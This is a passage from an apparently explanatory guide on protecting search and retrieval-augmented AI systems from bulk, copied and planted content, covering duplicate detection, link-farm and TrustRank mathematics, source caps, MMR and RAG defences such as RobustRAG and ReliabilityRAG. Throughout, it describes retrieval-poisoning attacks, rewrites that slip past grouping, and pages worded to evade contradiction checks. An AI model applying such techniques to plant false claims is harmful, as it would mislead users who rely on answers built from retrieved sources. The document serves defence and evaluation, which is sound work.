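Mixed authorship is harder to judge, partly because people disagree on how much machine editing should count. One dataset in the study treats a human text as machine prose even if a model changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram applies a label only after heavier editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release. False positives were rare for the plain "AI" label, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results.

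Detectors also disagree on real websites. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had flagged. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that GPTZero missed about 30% of articles from suspected AI news sites, almost the same share as Pangram. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) quotes Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy for version 3.0, but that figure is a poor guide to results on such sites.

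Even a perfect detector would filter poorly for quality. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the well-made synthetic pages were correct more often than the originals, so deleting them from the largest pool would have cut the share of correct pages from about 62% to 52%. The filter would also miss copies written by humans, which were common in the news sample from 2017 to 2019. A detector is more useful for describing a group that an operator has already found, such as 200 similar pages from one account.

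### Set thresholds on a labelled sample

Thresholds tuned on one corpus may not work on another. When Silcock and colleagues applied the MinHash settings they had tuned on old newspapers to modern web news, MinHash found 40 times as many duplicate pairs as their embedding model did, and many of those pairs were false. An operator needs a labelled sample from their own corpus to set thresholds.

Picking pairs at random wastes effort. On Silcock and colleagues' test days, only about one pair in 1,800 was a copy, so 1,000 random pairs would probably contain one copy or none. A better sample draws separately from pairs above the threshold, pairs just below it, and pairs on the same subject that the software did not group together. The operator then weights each result by the number of pairs in its category to get overall error rates.

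Two people should label the pairs without seeing the scores. Simple questions work best. In a blind check of 100 pairs, two members of Metales' team agreed in all 100 cases on whether there was any copying, but in only 84 on the kind of copying. The operator should choose thresholds on one part of the sample and measure errors on another.

The sample must be large enough to measure the error rate that matters. If one of 100 independent pairs is a false merge, the true rate could still be about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 pairs with no errors.

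To measure how many copies the detector misses, the operator can edit and rewrite a few hundred documents from the corpus, which gives pairs known to be copies. Copies that the detector has already found can't be used for this, because it would find them again.

Errors also need to be counted per group of copies, because one missed copy can look like a second source. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one copy in 57% of groups of ten. Real misses may cluster in fewer groups. Metales and colleagues generated 20 sets of ten rewrites, and their names-and-numbers test missed 6% of the copies. If those misses were independent, 46% of the sets would have at least one, but only 15% did.

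False merges also do harm. The team inserted claims into real news articles and showed phi4, one of the models from their repetition tests, a single report from each group. Its acceptance of reworded false claims fell from 67% to 14%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, largely because it had depended on repetition. An operator whose model behaves like Llama should check how grouping affects its acceptance of true claims before turning it on.

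### Delete the copies or keep them

Developers of training data usually delete copies, because repeated text wastes computation, but they differ on which version to keep. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent, and the *Wieszcz-XIX* team kept the longest. Neither rule suits a search corpus that contains mass-produced content, because the newest copy may be a scraper's and the longest may be padded with advertising. The earliest version is a better default, though it may lack later corrections. This works only if the dates come from the operator's own crawl, because publishers can backdate pages.

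In a search corpus, keeping every page and giving each one a group label is usually safer than deleting copies. A wrong merge is then easy to undo, and the ranker can use the labels to limit repetition. The copies are also evidence, since their dates, accounts and hosts may be the only things that connect the pages of a campaign. Exact copies can share one stored text, with a record of when and at which addresses it appeared.

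## Rank sources so that extra copies add little

After grouping the copies in a corpus, an operator still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Web search engines faced a similar decision about links more than twenty years ago. A link to a page works as a recommendation, and early rankers counted links with little regard for who had made them, so people began to manufacture links in bulk.

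### What a link farm gains

PageRank, the link-based algorithm that Google used, can be pictured as a person clicking through the web at random. At each step, the person follows a link on the current page with probability *c*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to any page on the web. A page's score is roughly the share of time the person spends on it. On a web of *N* pages, the score of page *i* is

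$$p_i=\frac{1-c}{N}+c\sum_{j\to i}\frac{p_j}{o_j}$$

where the sum covers every page *j* that links to *i*, and $o_j$ is the number of links on page *j*. A page that nobody links to gets only the first term, 0.15/*N*.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a link farm can gain. The farm has *k* pages (here *k* isn't the length of a result list), each of which links only to one target page, and the target links back to all of them. If the target's score is *t* and each farm page's score is *b*, then

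$$t=\frac{1-c}{N}+ckb,\qquad b=\frac{1-c}{N}+\frac{ct}{k}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for *t* gives

$$t=\frac{ck+1}{(1+c)N}$$

With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, the target scores about 460/*N*, roughly 3,000 times the score of a page that nobody links to. The target's score also grows almost in proportion to the size of the farm. Volume therefore helps far more here than in the earlier calculation with randomly varying relevance scores.

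A link from outside the farm can replace many farm pages. If a page with a score of 150/*N* has ten links, one of them to the target, that link raises the target's score as much as 100 extra farm pages would. This is why people would pay for links from well-connected sites.

Search engines can also detect farms by how heavily they depend on their own pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a method that recalculates the scores with random jumps only to known good pages and flags pages that lose most of their score. In a 2003 index from the search engine AltaVista, the method flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and about 95% of those were targets of very large farms. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many farms the method missed.

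### Start from vetted pages

TrustRank uses the same idea to rank pages. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) limits the random jumps to "seeds", pages that an expert has vetted. Every other page loses the first term of its score and can gain score only through a chain of links from a seed. A farm with no such chain scores zero, however many pages it has.

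Suppose the farm does get one link from a trusted page, and the link passes on a score of *λ*. Removing the first terms from the farm equations gives

$$t=\frac{c\lambda}{1-c^2}$$

The farm still makes the link worth 3.6 times what it would be to a target with no links of its own, but one farm page now has the same effect as a thousand. An operator would want any ranking of sources to work the same way, so that volume alone adds nothing.

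Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's 31 million sites with 178 seeds. They divided the sites into 20 groups by score and checked 50 sites from each PageRank group by hand. In the second-highest PageRank group (sites ranked 87th to 751st), almost 20% of the usable sample was spam. A spam site would have needed roughly 5,000 linking sites to match that group's average score under the farm formula, so these spammers had either very large farms or good outside links. The five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam.

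TrustRank was less useful further down its ranking. Keeping only the ten highest groups would have raised the share of good sites from 82% to 86%, but it would also have discarded 45% of the good sites in the sample.

Someone also has to choose the seeds. The team considered only sites listed in a major web directory, and accepted only those with a clear authority behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company. It could not judge 43 of the 1,000 sample sites, mainly East Asian ones, because they had no English translation. Seeds picked this way will favour languages and institutions the selectors already know.

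This also hurts new and small publishers. About 13 million of the sites, or 43%, had no incoming links, so they scored zero along with the isolated farms. The team considered this acceptable because such sites already ranked low. A zero score matters more when an AI system gets a narrow question and the only good answer is on a page with no incoming links.

TrustRank cannot distinguish earned links from bought ones either. Spammers also got links from trusted sites by posting on unmoderated message boards or copying useful documentation that others would link to.

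### Content farms and the Panda update

By 2011, Google had to deal with cheap articles as well as cheap links. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change, later known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of whole sites if they copied others or offered little of use. It noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Penalizing the whole site makes mass publishing riskier, because each additional poor page may harm the ranking of the publisher's better ones.

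As evidence that Panda worked, Google reported that the update had demoted 84% of the few dozen domains people most often blocked with a browser extension. That figure doesn't show how many decent sites Panda demoted by mistake.

Google extended Panda to all English-language users in April 2011. Soon afterwards, Search Engine Land's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%* reported that Google traffic had fallen by an estimated 29% at Demand Media's how-to site eHow and 80% at its question site Answerbag. Demand Media, a leading content-farm company, admitted that Panda had affected its sites but said outside estimates were significantly overstated. Even if they were, the effect was probably large, since CBS News' *Demand Media's Traffic Drops, After Google Search Change (Exclusive)* cited separate data in which some farms had lost more than half their traffic after Panda's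 first release.

Demoting copies can lead people to reword them, as happened after Panda. Poynter (2011) reported that online shops lost rankings too, especially those whose product descriptions also appeared on many other sites. This created demand for cheap new text written only to restore the shops' rankings. Such rewriting now costs almost nothing, whereas in 2011 it took a writer's time.

### Whether quality signals have held up

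*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones", from August 2022 to September 2023. About every two weeks for most of that time, the researchers collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a site commission when a reader buys something. For comparison, they ran the same searches with BM25 on a collection of 200 million popular pages.

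| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Results that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| BM25 baseline | 18% | 39% |

BM25, a simple ranking formula, returned less commercial content than Google, but the gap is much smaller than it appears in the first column. The commercial engines also found more reviews, which the searches asked for, and reviews often carry affiliate links. For every 100 review pages, there were about 54 affiliate pages on Startpage, 46 with BM25 and 71 on Bing. Publishers also tune their pages for Google and Bing, not for a research tool, so BM25 might do worse if they tuned pages for it.

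Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the year. Spam sites often vanished after an update, and affiliate pages then slowly returned until the next one. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start, and Bing's most link-heavy pages improved more. But the pages' vocabulary became steadily more repetitive on all the engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues treat as a sign of declining quality.

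The study also found that publishers used sites that already had good standing. Sites that entered Startpage's 30 most frequent results for the first time were most often magazines, which suggests that adding a section of thin reviews to an established site worked well. Some of the spam sites had probably been sold or hijacked, so their new operators may have inherited the old links.

The later *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of subjects. The researchers ran each of 1.4 million queries shared on social media three times, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages returned for a query appeared again in the next round, but the average quality rating of the sites barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale of 0 to 1, although Google completed three core updates and two spam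 updates in that time.

The updates may have done little, or they may have held quality steady while the supply of poor pages grew. There was no version of Google without the updates to compare against, so it's unclear which happened. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so they don't show when a magazine has added bad reviews.

*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) points out that few reliable long-run measurements of search quality exist. New ones may be harder to make. According to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence*, since September 2026 Google has sometimes returned a different page to visitors it suspects are rank-tracking tools, with social media and forum sites replacing some of the usual results. Estimates of the affected share range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. Anyone who repeated these studies with automated searches could mistake the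 altered pages for a real change in ranking.

### Cap the places one source can take

Operators of private RAG systems can also cap the number of results from each source. The software goes down the ranked candidates and skips any page whose source has reached the cap. In the earlier garden example, ten near-identical pages took the first ten places. A cap of one page per group of copies would return the herbicide shop's page to second place, where it was before the copies appeared.

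If a list has ten places and each source is capped at two, a publisher needs at least five sources to fill it, however many pages each source has. How well a cap works therefore depends on what counts as a source.

Counting sources by web domain is the simplest method, but domains are also the easiest thing for a publisher to multiply. The posts that the Fudan team bought appeared on five platforms, so a cap of one per domain would have left up to five of them eligible. DoubleVerify caught a group with over 200 AI-written sites, enough to fill twenty lists of ten results without repeating a domain. Capping each group of copies works better against these publishers, provided the software can recognise their rewrites. Capping each owner would work better still, but a search operator rarely knows who owns every site.

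A cap on domains can also remove the best material. Suppose someone asks how to configure a program, and the five most useful pages are all in its maker's documentation. A cap of one page per domain would replace four of them with whatever ranks next, which may well be scraped tutorials. A cap on copies would keep all five because their text differs. The operator could instead exempt specialist sources from the domain cap, but someone would then have to choose them, as with TrustRank's seeds.

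The cap on each source should apply to the final list. If a system turns one question into four searches and caps each separately, a source limited to one result per search can still take four places in the list.

### Choose a different page over a near-copy

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, reduces repetition without needing groups. It fills the list one place at a time and gives each candidate a penalty for resembling a page it has already chosen. In the version in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the next page is the candidate *i* with the highest value of

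$$\alpha\, r_i-(1-\alpha)\max_{j\in W}\cos(i,j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate's relevance to the query, and *W* is the set of pages already chosen. The similarity between two pages' embeddings, cos(*i*, *j*), is near 1 for near-copies. The setting *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how much relevance counts compared with variety.

Suppose someone asks whether Brackley weed powder, an invented product, is safe for bees, and the manufacturer's press release is already ranked first. Three pages are candidates for second place, and their relevance and similarity values are also invented.

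| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the release | Value at *α* = 0.9 | Value at *α* = 0.7 | Value at *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint of the press release | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Beekeepers' count of their hives | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Page about the powder's price | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

With *α* at 0.7, the beekeepers' page scores higher than the reprint even though it is less relevant. At 0.9, the penalty is too weak and the reprint scores highest. At 0.5, the page about the price scores highest because it resembles the press release least, although it doesn't answer the question. An operator therefore has to tune *α* on questions for which the useful pages are known.

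MMR compares only the pages' content, so spreading the same text over many domains doesn't defeat it. Rewriting the text is more effective. In the embedding tests by Metales and colleagues, machine rewrites were typically only about 0.05 more similar to the original than independent reports of the same event. At *α* = 0.7, that difference adds 0.015 to a rewrite's penalty, and a relevance advantage of just over 0.02 would cancel it. MMR can therefore exclude an independent report almost as readily as a paraphrased copy. It can also exclude a specialist's second page on a subject if that page is similar to the first.

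Tests of MMR in RAG systems have had mixed results. They often use nDCG, a score that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. *RAG-NIMBF* (2026) found that MMR raised nDCG for the top five documents by 4 to 11 percentage points. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered nDCG for the top ten in corpora on specialised subjects.

*Finding the Right Balance* (2026) suggests that the losses may occur because variety for its own sake brings in passages that are related to the question but don't contain the answer. These are the passages most likely to mislead the answering model. Standard nDCG also gives full credit to a relevant page that repeats the one above it, so removing a copy can lower the score without making the answer worse. Ross and colleagues found that extra copies barely changed the share of correct answers, which suggests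 that an operator loses little by removing true duplicates. These results cover the drawbacks of variety in ordinary use, not how well MMR resists manipulation.

### Sites where anyone can post

A site's reputation is a poor guide to a page's quality if anyone can post on the site. Gyöngyi and colleagues excluded 22 hosts of personal pages from their evaluation because each had too many independent contributors to be classed as good or bad. AI search services often cite such sites. In the Fudan team's live tests, the choice of site mattered far more than the number of posts.

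Established publishers can have the same problem. Fortune (2024) described "SEO parasites" that exploit legitimate web pages to promote products for commission.

For such sites, an operator can assign standing to the account or section that published a page. A new account on a popular platform would then start with no more standing than a new website. An old account isn't necessarily trustworthy, though. The accounts behind the Fudan team's purchase had previously written about unrelated businesses, so the operator should also check whether an account has a record of writing about the page's subject.

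An operator who buys search results from another company also needs to know which quality signals that company applies. ChatGPT sent visitors to Yesilyurt's site of invented statistics even though Google had dropped the site's pages.

### A test with planted documents

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a score like PageRank could protect a RAG system. Documents in a private corpus seldom link to one another, so a language model judged how closely each document continued the discussion in an earlier one, and a close match counted as a link. The system retrieved twice as many documents as it needed, then kept the higher-scoring half. The answering model also received the scores and was told to prefer documents with high ones.

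The main test used MS MARCO questions with one to five planted texts each, taken from the PoisonedRAG experiments. The scores improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The team also asked five questions about hacking groups, with ten planted texts for each. The system answered four correctly and declined the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted texts.

In another example, a single planted blog post described an attacker's web domain as harmless. The model repeated the claim when it didn't have the scores, but with them it replied that it didn't know, which is the right answer when no reliable source exists.

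These results are direct evidence that ranking by source can reduce manipulation in a current type of system, but the conditions were favourable because Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the scores. Their method may also be vulnerable to bulk content. It treats agreement as a link, so later rewrites of a false document could all count as links to it and form a link farm, even if nobody placed a link. Ten planted texts weren't enough to do this in the hacking-group test, and the team did not test hundreds. In the four questions that the system answered, no planted text scored above 0.33, while the best correct source scored at least 0.85.

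As one remedy, Jia and colleagues suggest starting the scores from a small set of verified authors, as TrustRank starts from vetted pages. A genuine first report from an unknown author would then score low, as it already does in the tested version. They note that this is a serious drawback in security work, where first reports matter most, but they did not measure how often it happens.

An operator can test any of these controls by adding one, ten and a hundred rewrites of a harmless invented claim to a private copy of the corpus. Comparing the results with the control on and off shows how far the rewrites fall in the ranking and how many good documents drop out of the results with them. Outsiders can't switch off a commercial service's controls, so they usually can't tell whether a page is missing because of the site's low standing or because the service hadn't indexed it yet.

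## Make answers hold up when many results are bulk content

Some bulk pages will get past any grouping or ranking, so an operator also needs defences that act on the result list. An ordinary RAG system gives the answering model all the listed pages at once, so one false page can sway the whole answer. Several newer designs have the model read the pages separately and then combine its answers. They hold up well against a few bad pages, but most assume that good pages outnumber bad ones.

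### Read each page separately, then vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. It splits the result list into small groups, by default one page each. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know", so a false page can corrupt only its own group's answer.

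For multiple-choice questions, the system then takes a vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again. Another version adds up each possible next word's probabilities across the separate runs.

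The guarantee for voting is simple counting. Suppose at most *b* pages on the list are bad, and consider only the votes from good pages, with $v_1$ for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up. Bad pages can add at most *b* votes to the runner-up, so the leader always wins if

$$v_1-v_2>b$$

When one page in ten is bad, nine good pages remain. If six of those give the right answer, two give the same wrong answer and one gives none, the right answer leads by four. The bad page can't overturn that lead, whatever text it contains.

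The team tested the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B on 100 questions about current events, using ten Google results for each. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 71% correctly, about the same as ordinary RAG (69%). For 38% of the questions, the team could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put on one page, so 38% is the lowest accuracy possible under such an attack. When the team planted one false text per question, the keyword version answered 72% correctly, while ordinary RAG fell to 16%. If five of the ten pages are corrupted, the team can't prove that any answer would stay correct.

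RobustRAG does worse on long answers because keywords lose most of the detail. On short biographies, the keyword version scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 78.4 for ordinary RAG.

### Keep the largest set of pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loss by using the separate answers only to choose pages. The system works in four steps.

1. The model answers the question from each page alone. The system drops pages that yield "I don't know".
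2. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets tie, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The answering model reads the full text of the pages in that set and writes the answer.

Suppose pages 1 and 3 agree, pages 2 and 4 agree, and the two pairs contradict each other. Since the pairs are the same size, the system uses rank as a sign of reliability and keeps pages 1 and 3.

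If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, and the good pages all agree and form a majority, the system keeps exactly the good pages. With an imperfect detector, the proof covers lists in which at most a fifth of the pages are bad, and it shows only that the chance of keeping a bad page shrinks quickly as the list grows.

The detector must also rarely report contradictions between good pages. With eight good pages, the proof holds only if these false alarms occur in fewer than 6.25% of pairs, and with sixteen the limit is half that. For short lists, the simulations are more informative. In simulations with ten pages, where the detector had a false alarm rate of 5% and missed 20% to 40% of contradictions, bad pages rarely got into the chosen set unless more than about three of the ten were bad.

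The next table shows accuracy on the same 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini, when one of the ten pages was false.

| Method | No false page | False page ranked first | False page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

With 100 questions, the gaps between the two defences are too small to be convincing on their own. The effect of rank is better supported. Across three models and four datasets, ReliabilityRAG scored higher when the false page was ranked last in 10 of 12 comparisons.

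Checking every possible set takes too long with 50 pages, so the system draws 20 random pairs of pages, favouring higher-ranked ones. It then looks for the largest consistent set among the answers generated from each pair. With Mistral-7B, a planted page reached the final set for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th, and under 1% when it ranked last.

Relying on rank therefore helps against bad pages near the bottom of the list but makes a bad page at the top more dangerous. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines make the top places hard to capture. Their argument is less reassuring for well-made bulk content, which made up 81% of the result list in one of Yu and colleagues' tests.

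### Eight bulk pages out of ten

Suppose someone asks whether Brackley weed powder, the invented product from earlier examples, is safe for bees. Eight of the ten listed pages rewrite the manufacturer's press release, which calls the powder safe. The other two, a university trial and a beekeepers' hive count, both report harm.

A vote gives "safe", eight to two. ReliabilityRAG also returns "safe", because the eight rewrites form the largest set of results that don't contradict one another. Ranking the trial and the hive count first and second wouldn't help, since rank only breaks ties.

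Grouping the rewrites as one source reverses the result, but only if the grouping is accurate.

| How the system counts | "Safe" | "Harmful" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page separately | 8 | 2 | Safe |
| All eight rewrites as one source | 1 | 2 | Harmful |
| One rewrite left out of the group | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Two rewrites left out | 3 | 2 | Safe |

If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, it groups all eight correctly about 51% of the time. It misses one copy 36% of the time, which produces a tie, and two or more 13% of the time, which lets the bulk claim win. Grouping also frees seven places on the list. The operator can fill them with lower-ranked pages from other sources, so that missed copies are less likely to change the result.

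The model can then receive one entry per group that names every outlet. Schuster and colleagues provide some support for this format, because adding a second name to a single copy of a table had little effect on the models' answers, while repeating the table had a large effect.

Voting can fail with far fewer than eight bad pages, because many good pages don't contain the answer. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the Google results for the current-events questions contained the correct answer word for word. These results were short search extracts, so full pages would contain it more often. Even so, three false pages that agreed could outnumber the pages with the correct answer in a typical list of ten.

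Before testing larger attacks, the team removed this problem by editing the lists so that every page contained the right answer. When the four lowest-ranked of ten pages carried planted instructions to the model, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%.

### Train the model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also tried instructing the answering model to judge credibility and disregard repetition, but this usually wasn't enough to correct it. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that an instruction doesn't change the model's learned response to repeated text, so the model has to detect and discount the copies each time.

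The team then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, with a frozen copy of the same model as its teacher. Each training example had two versions. One contained two conflicting tables, and the other contained the same two tables with one of them repeated. The teacher answered only the version without repetition. Training pushed the student's answers to both versions towards that one teacher answer, so that the extra copy made no difference. It minimised

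$$0.2\,D(T_{\text{once}}\,\|\,S_{\text{once}})+0.8\,D(T_{\text{once}}\,\|\,S_{\text{repeated}})$$

where *T* and *S* are the teacher's and the student's answer probabilities, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalises any response to repetition.

The training set had 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The team tested the student on 361 other entities, with government and social media sources it had not seen in training. The table gives the results in percentage points.

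| Government table against | Repetition effect, before | Repetition effect, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| A social media table | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source. These results come from training combined with an instruction to consider credibility, so training alone may achieve less.

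The method looks promising for operators who can retrain their model, but the evidence covers only one small model and exact copies of tables, while bulk content consists mostly of rewrites. The team also didn't test whether the student model still gives weight to independent reports that agree in different words. A model that had learned to ignore those reports would be worse. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have worked in their simple setting but is harder in a real corpus.

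### Protect correct answers that few pages support

Voting works poorly when a question has more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG for such questions. It assigns each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which ones it accepts. Each agent then receives the summary and may revise its answer. The process ends after three rounds, or sooner if no agent changes its answer.

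If only one document mentions the professor named Michael Jordan, its agent can keep his birth year in the discussion while the other agents give the basketball player's. The aggregator can then report both years, each matched to the right person.

MADAM-RAG's gains depend on the kind of conflict between documents. On FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and some documents have been altered, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 27.3% to 43.1%. On RAMDocs, the team's own mixture of ambiguous questions, false documents and irrelevant ones, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. With 500 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 72B improved more on RAMDocs, from 20.6% to 26.4%.

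In its test of increasing misinformation, the team added at most three false documents per question, so the results don't show what would happen with eight. An aggregator that receives eight matching answers may well treat them as a consensus, especially since all the agents are copies of one model.

An operator can also have the system search for opposing material. For the weed powder, it could run a second search for evidence of harm to bees and reserve a few places for the results. In Naphade's experiment with contested questions, models changed far fewer of their answers when the list began with one document for each side. This supports the approach only indirectly, because Naphade chose the documents in advance and was not testing a defence. On a settled question, a search for the other side may mostly return fringe pages, so the system should still group and rank the results.

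### Let the system report a conflict

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that can report a disagreement or abstain instead of choosing an answer. A small model reads each passage and divides one unit of support between the candidate answers and "undecided". The system then combines the passages one at a time. Where two passages support different answers, it moves 60% of the conflicting support to "undecided". The system answers normally if the final undecided share is below 35%, reports the disagreement if it is between 35% and 65%, and abstains if it is higher.

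On questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of its responses contained an unsupported or false statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved documents. But it also abstained more often, in 39.2% of responses compared with 25.1%. If only the responses that gave an answer contained such statements, the rate among those answers fell only from about 60% to 57%. The team argues that abstaining more often doesn't fully explain the gain, because a score for factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1.

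Hossain and colleagues' method doesn't solve the problem of eight bulk pages, because it counts every restatement of a claim as further support. Suppose each page in the weed-powder list gives 80% of its support to its own claim. Under the published formula, if the eight rewrites come after the trial and the hive count, the undecided share ends below 1% and the system answers "safe". If the rewrites come first, "harmful" leads, because later pages get more weight. If the rewrites are counted as one source, "harmful" leads in any order.

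### Check what a defence prevents and what it breaks

Tests of these defences often report an attack success rate, the share of questions for which the answer contains the attacker's claim. Dahal and Xiong showed that this score alone can miss a lot. They collected four answers to each question, with and without planted text, each with and without the defence.

One of the defences, an adapted version of TrustRAG, filters out suspicious documents and checks the rest against the model's internal knowledge. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, it removed the false claim from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so 60 of the 100 answers contained it with or without the defence. Counting only the prevented attacks would suggest that the defence had cut successful attacks by a third.

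A manual review then found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 new answers endorsed the false claim. The other 14 mentioned it to question or reject it. Counting endorsements instead of mentions also changed which defence performed best on 100 questions from Natural Questions.

| Defence | Answers that mention the planted claim | Answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
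| Keyword voting, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 46 | 7 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

The cautionary instruction made things worse on HotpotQA too. This was one instruction on one small model, but an operator shouldn't assume that a warning in the prompt is harmless.

A defence against bulk content also needs testing with more than one bad page. Detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one planted text, but none of 96 when each had five, enough to fill the whole list of results. Keyword voting also failed with five planted texts. Of its clearly judged answers, 71% endorsed the false claim, compared with 10% for TrustRAG. TrustRAG probably did better because it can use the model's own knowledge, which would be little help with a new product.

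TrustRAG's effect on ordinary questions is unclear. On 200 HotpotQA questions without planted text, the judging model couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect. A defence that makes answers vague will lower the attack success rate and make the system less useful.

An operator should therefore run the system with and without the defence on the same ordinary questions. If the defence spoils 10% of answers and corrects 5%, the operator needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the net loss. The operator should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, both for questions the corpus can answer and for ones it can't.

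The test set should also include questions with two right answers and questions that only one page answers correctly. ReliabilityRAG could fail on these because it discards the smaller of two contradictory sets of pages, even when both are accurate.

Tests of a defence should include attacks designed to get around it. In Thornton's tests on security questions, combining two rankers stopped the attacks tuned to one of them but not all of those tuned to both. Shen and colleagues tried one attack designed to avoid their contradiction check. When the planted page ranked first, it reached the final set for 72% of questions instead of 61%, but accuracy didn't fall because the wording that avoided the check was also less persuasive. They didn't test pages that lead the model to one answer when it reads them alone and a different answer when it reads them with other pages, and their proof doesn't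 cover such pages.

The last thing to measure is how much time and computation these methods add. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. With ten pages, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 seconds for ordinary RAG, and most of the extra time went on processing each page separately. MADAM-RAG can need 33 model calls for ten documents, since each of three rounds uses ten agents and an aggregator. An operator might reserve these methods for questions where a mistake would do real harm.

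### When there is little reliable material

Combining answers can't help if the list contains no good page. Grouping often reveals this by showing that ten results come from one source. The system can then tell the user, decline to answer, or leave the gap for someone to fill.

Telling the user may take only one sentence, such as "The only source found is the manufacturer's press release." Leaving this to the model is risky. Even EvidentialRAG, which Hossain and colleagues designed to report disagreement, did so properly in only 51% of conflicting cases. A warning can also have too much effect. Metales and colleagues' note about reprints led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims. Software that already has the group labels could instead add the sentence to the answer.

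Models seldom abstain on their own. Schuster and colleagues offered 13 models the option "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing in the two tables could settle the question, but eight of the models gave it an average probability below 10%. Information about sources may help, as it did when AuthRank declined a question after retrieving only planted texts. A fixed rule, such as declining health and safety questions when the only source is the seller, would be more predictable.

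Publishing good material is the only one of these remedies that gives the user an answer. The Fudan team's experiments suggest that a few pages can be enough, because AI services cited even a single post on an often-cited site when nobody else had written about the subject. An accurate page should benefit from the same lack of competition, but it is less certain to determine the answer once false pages exist. In Makosiewicz's test, Gemini and Perplexity often repeated planted claims even though the company had published official denials.

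The operator of a private system has more control. A log of questions the system declined to answer shows which pages are missing, and staff can write them and add them to the corpus the same day. If the corpus already contains a false source, adding one good page only produces a tie. A rewrite of the good page wouldn't break the tie, because the system should group the two together, so the operator needs a second, independently researched source.
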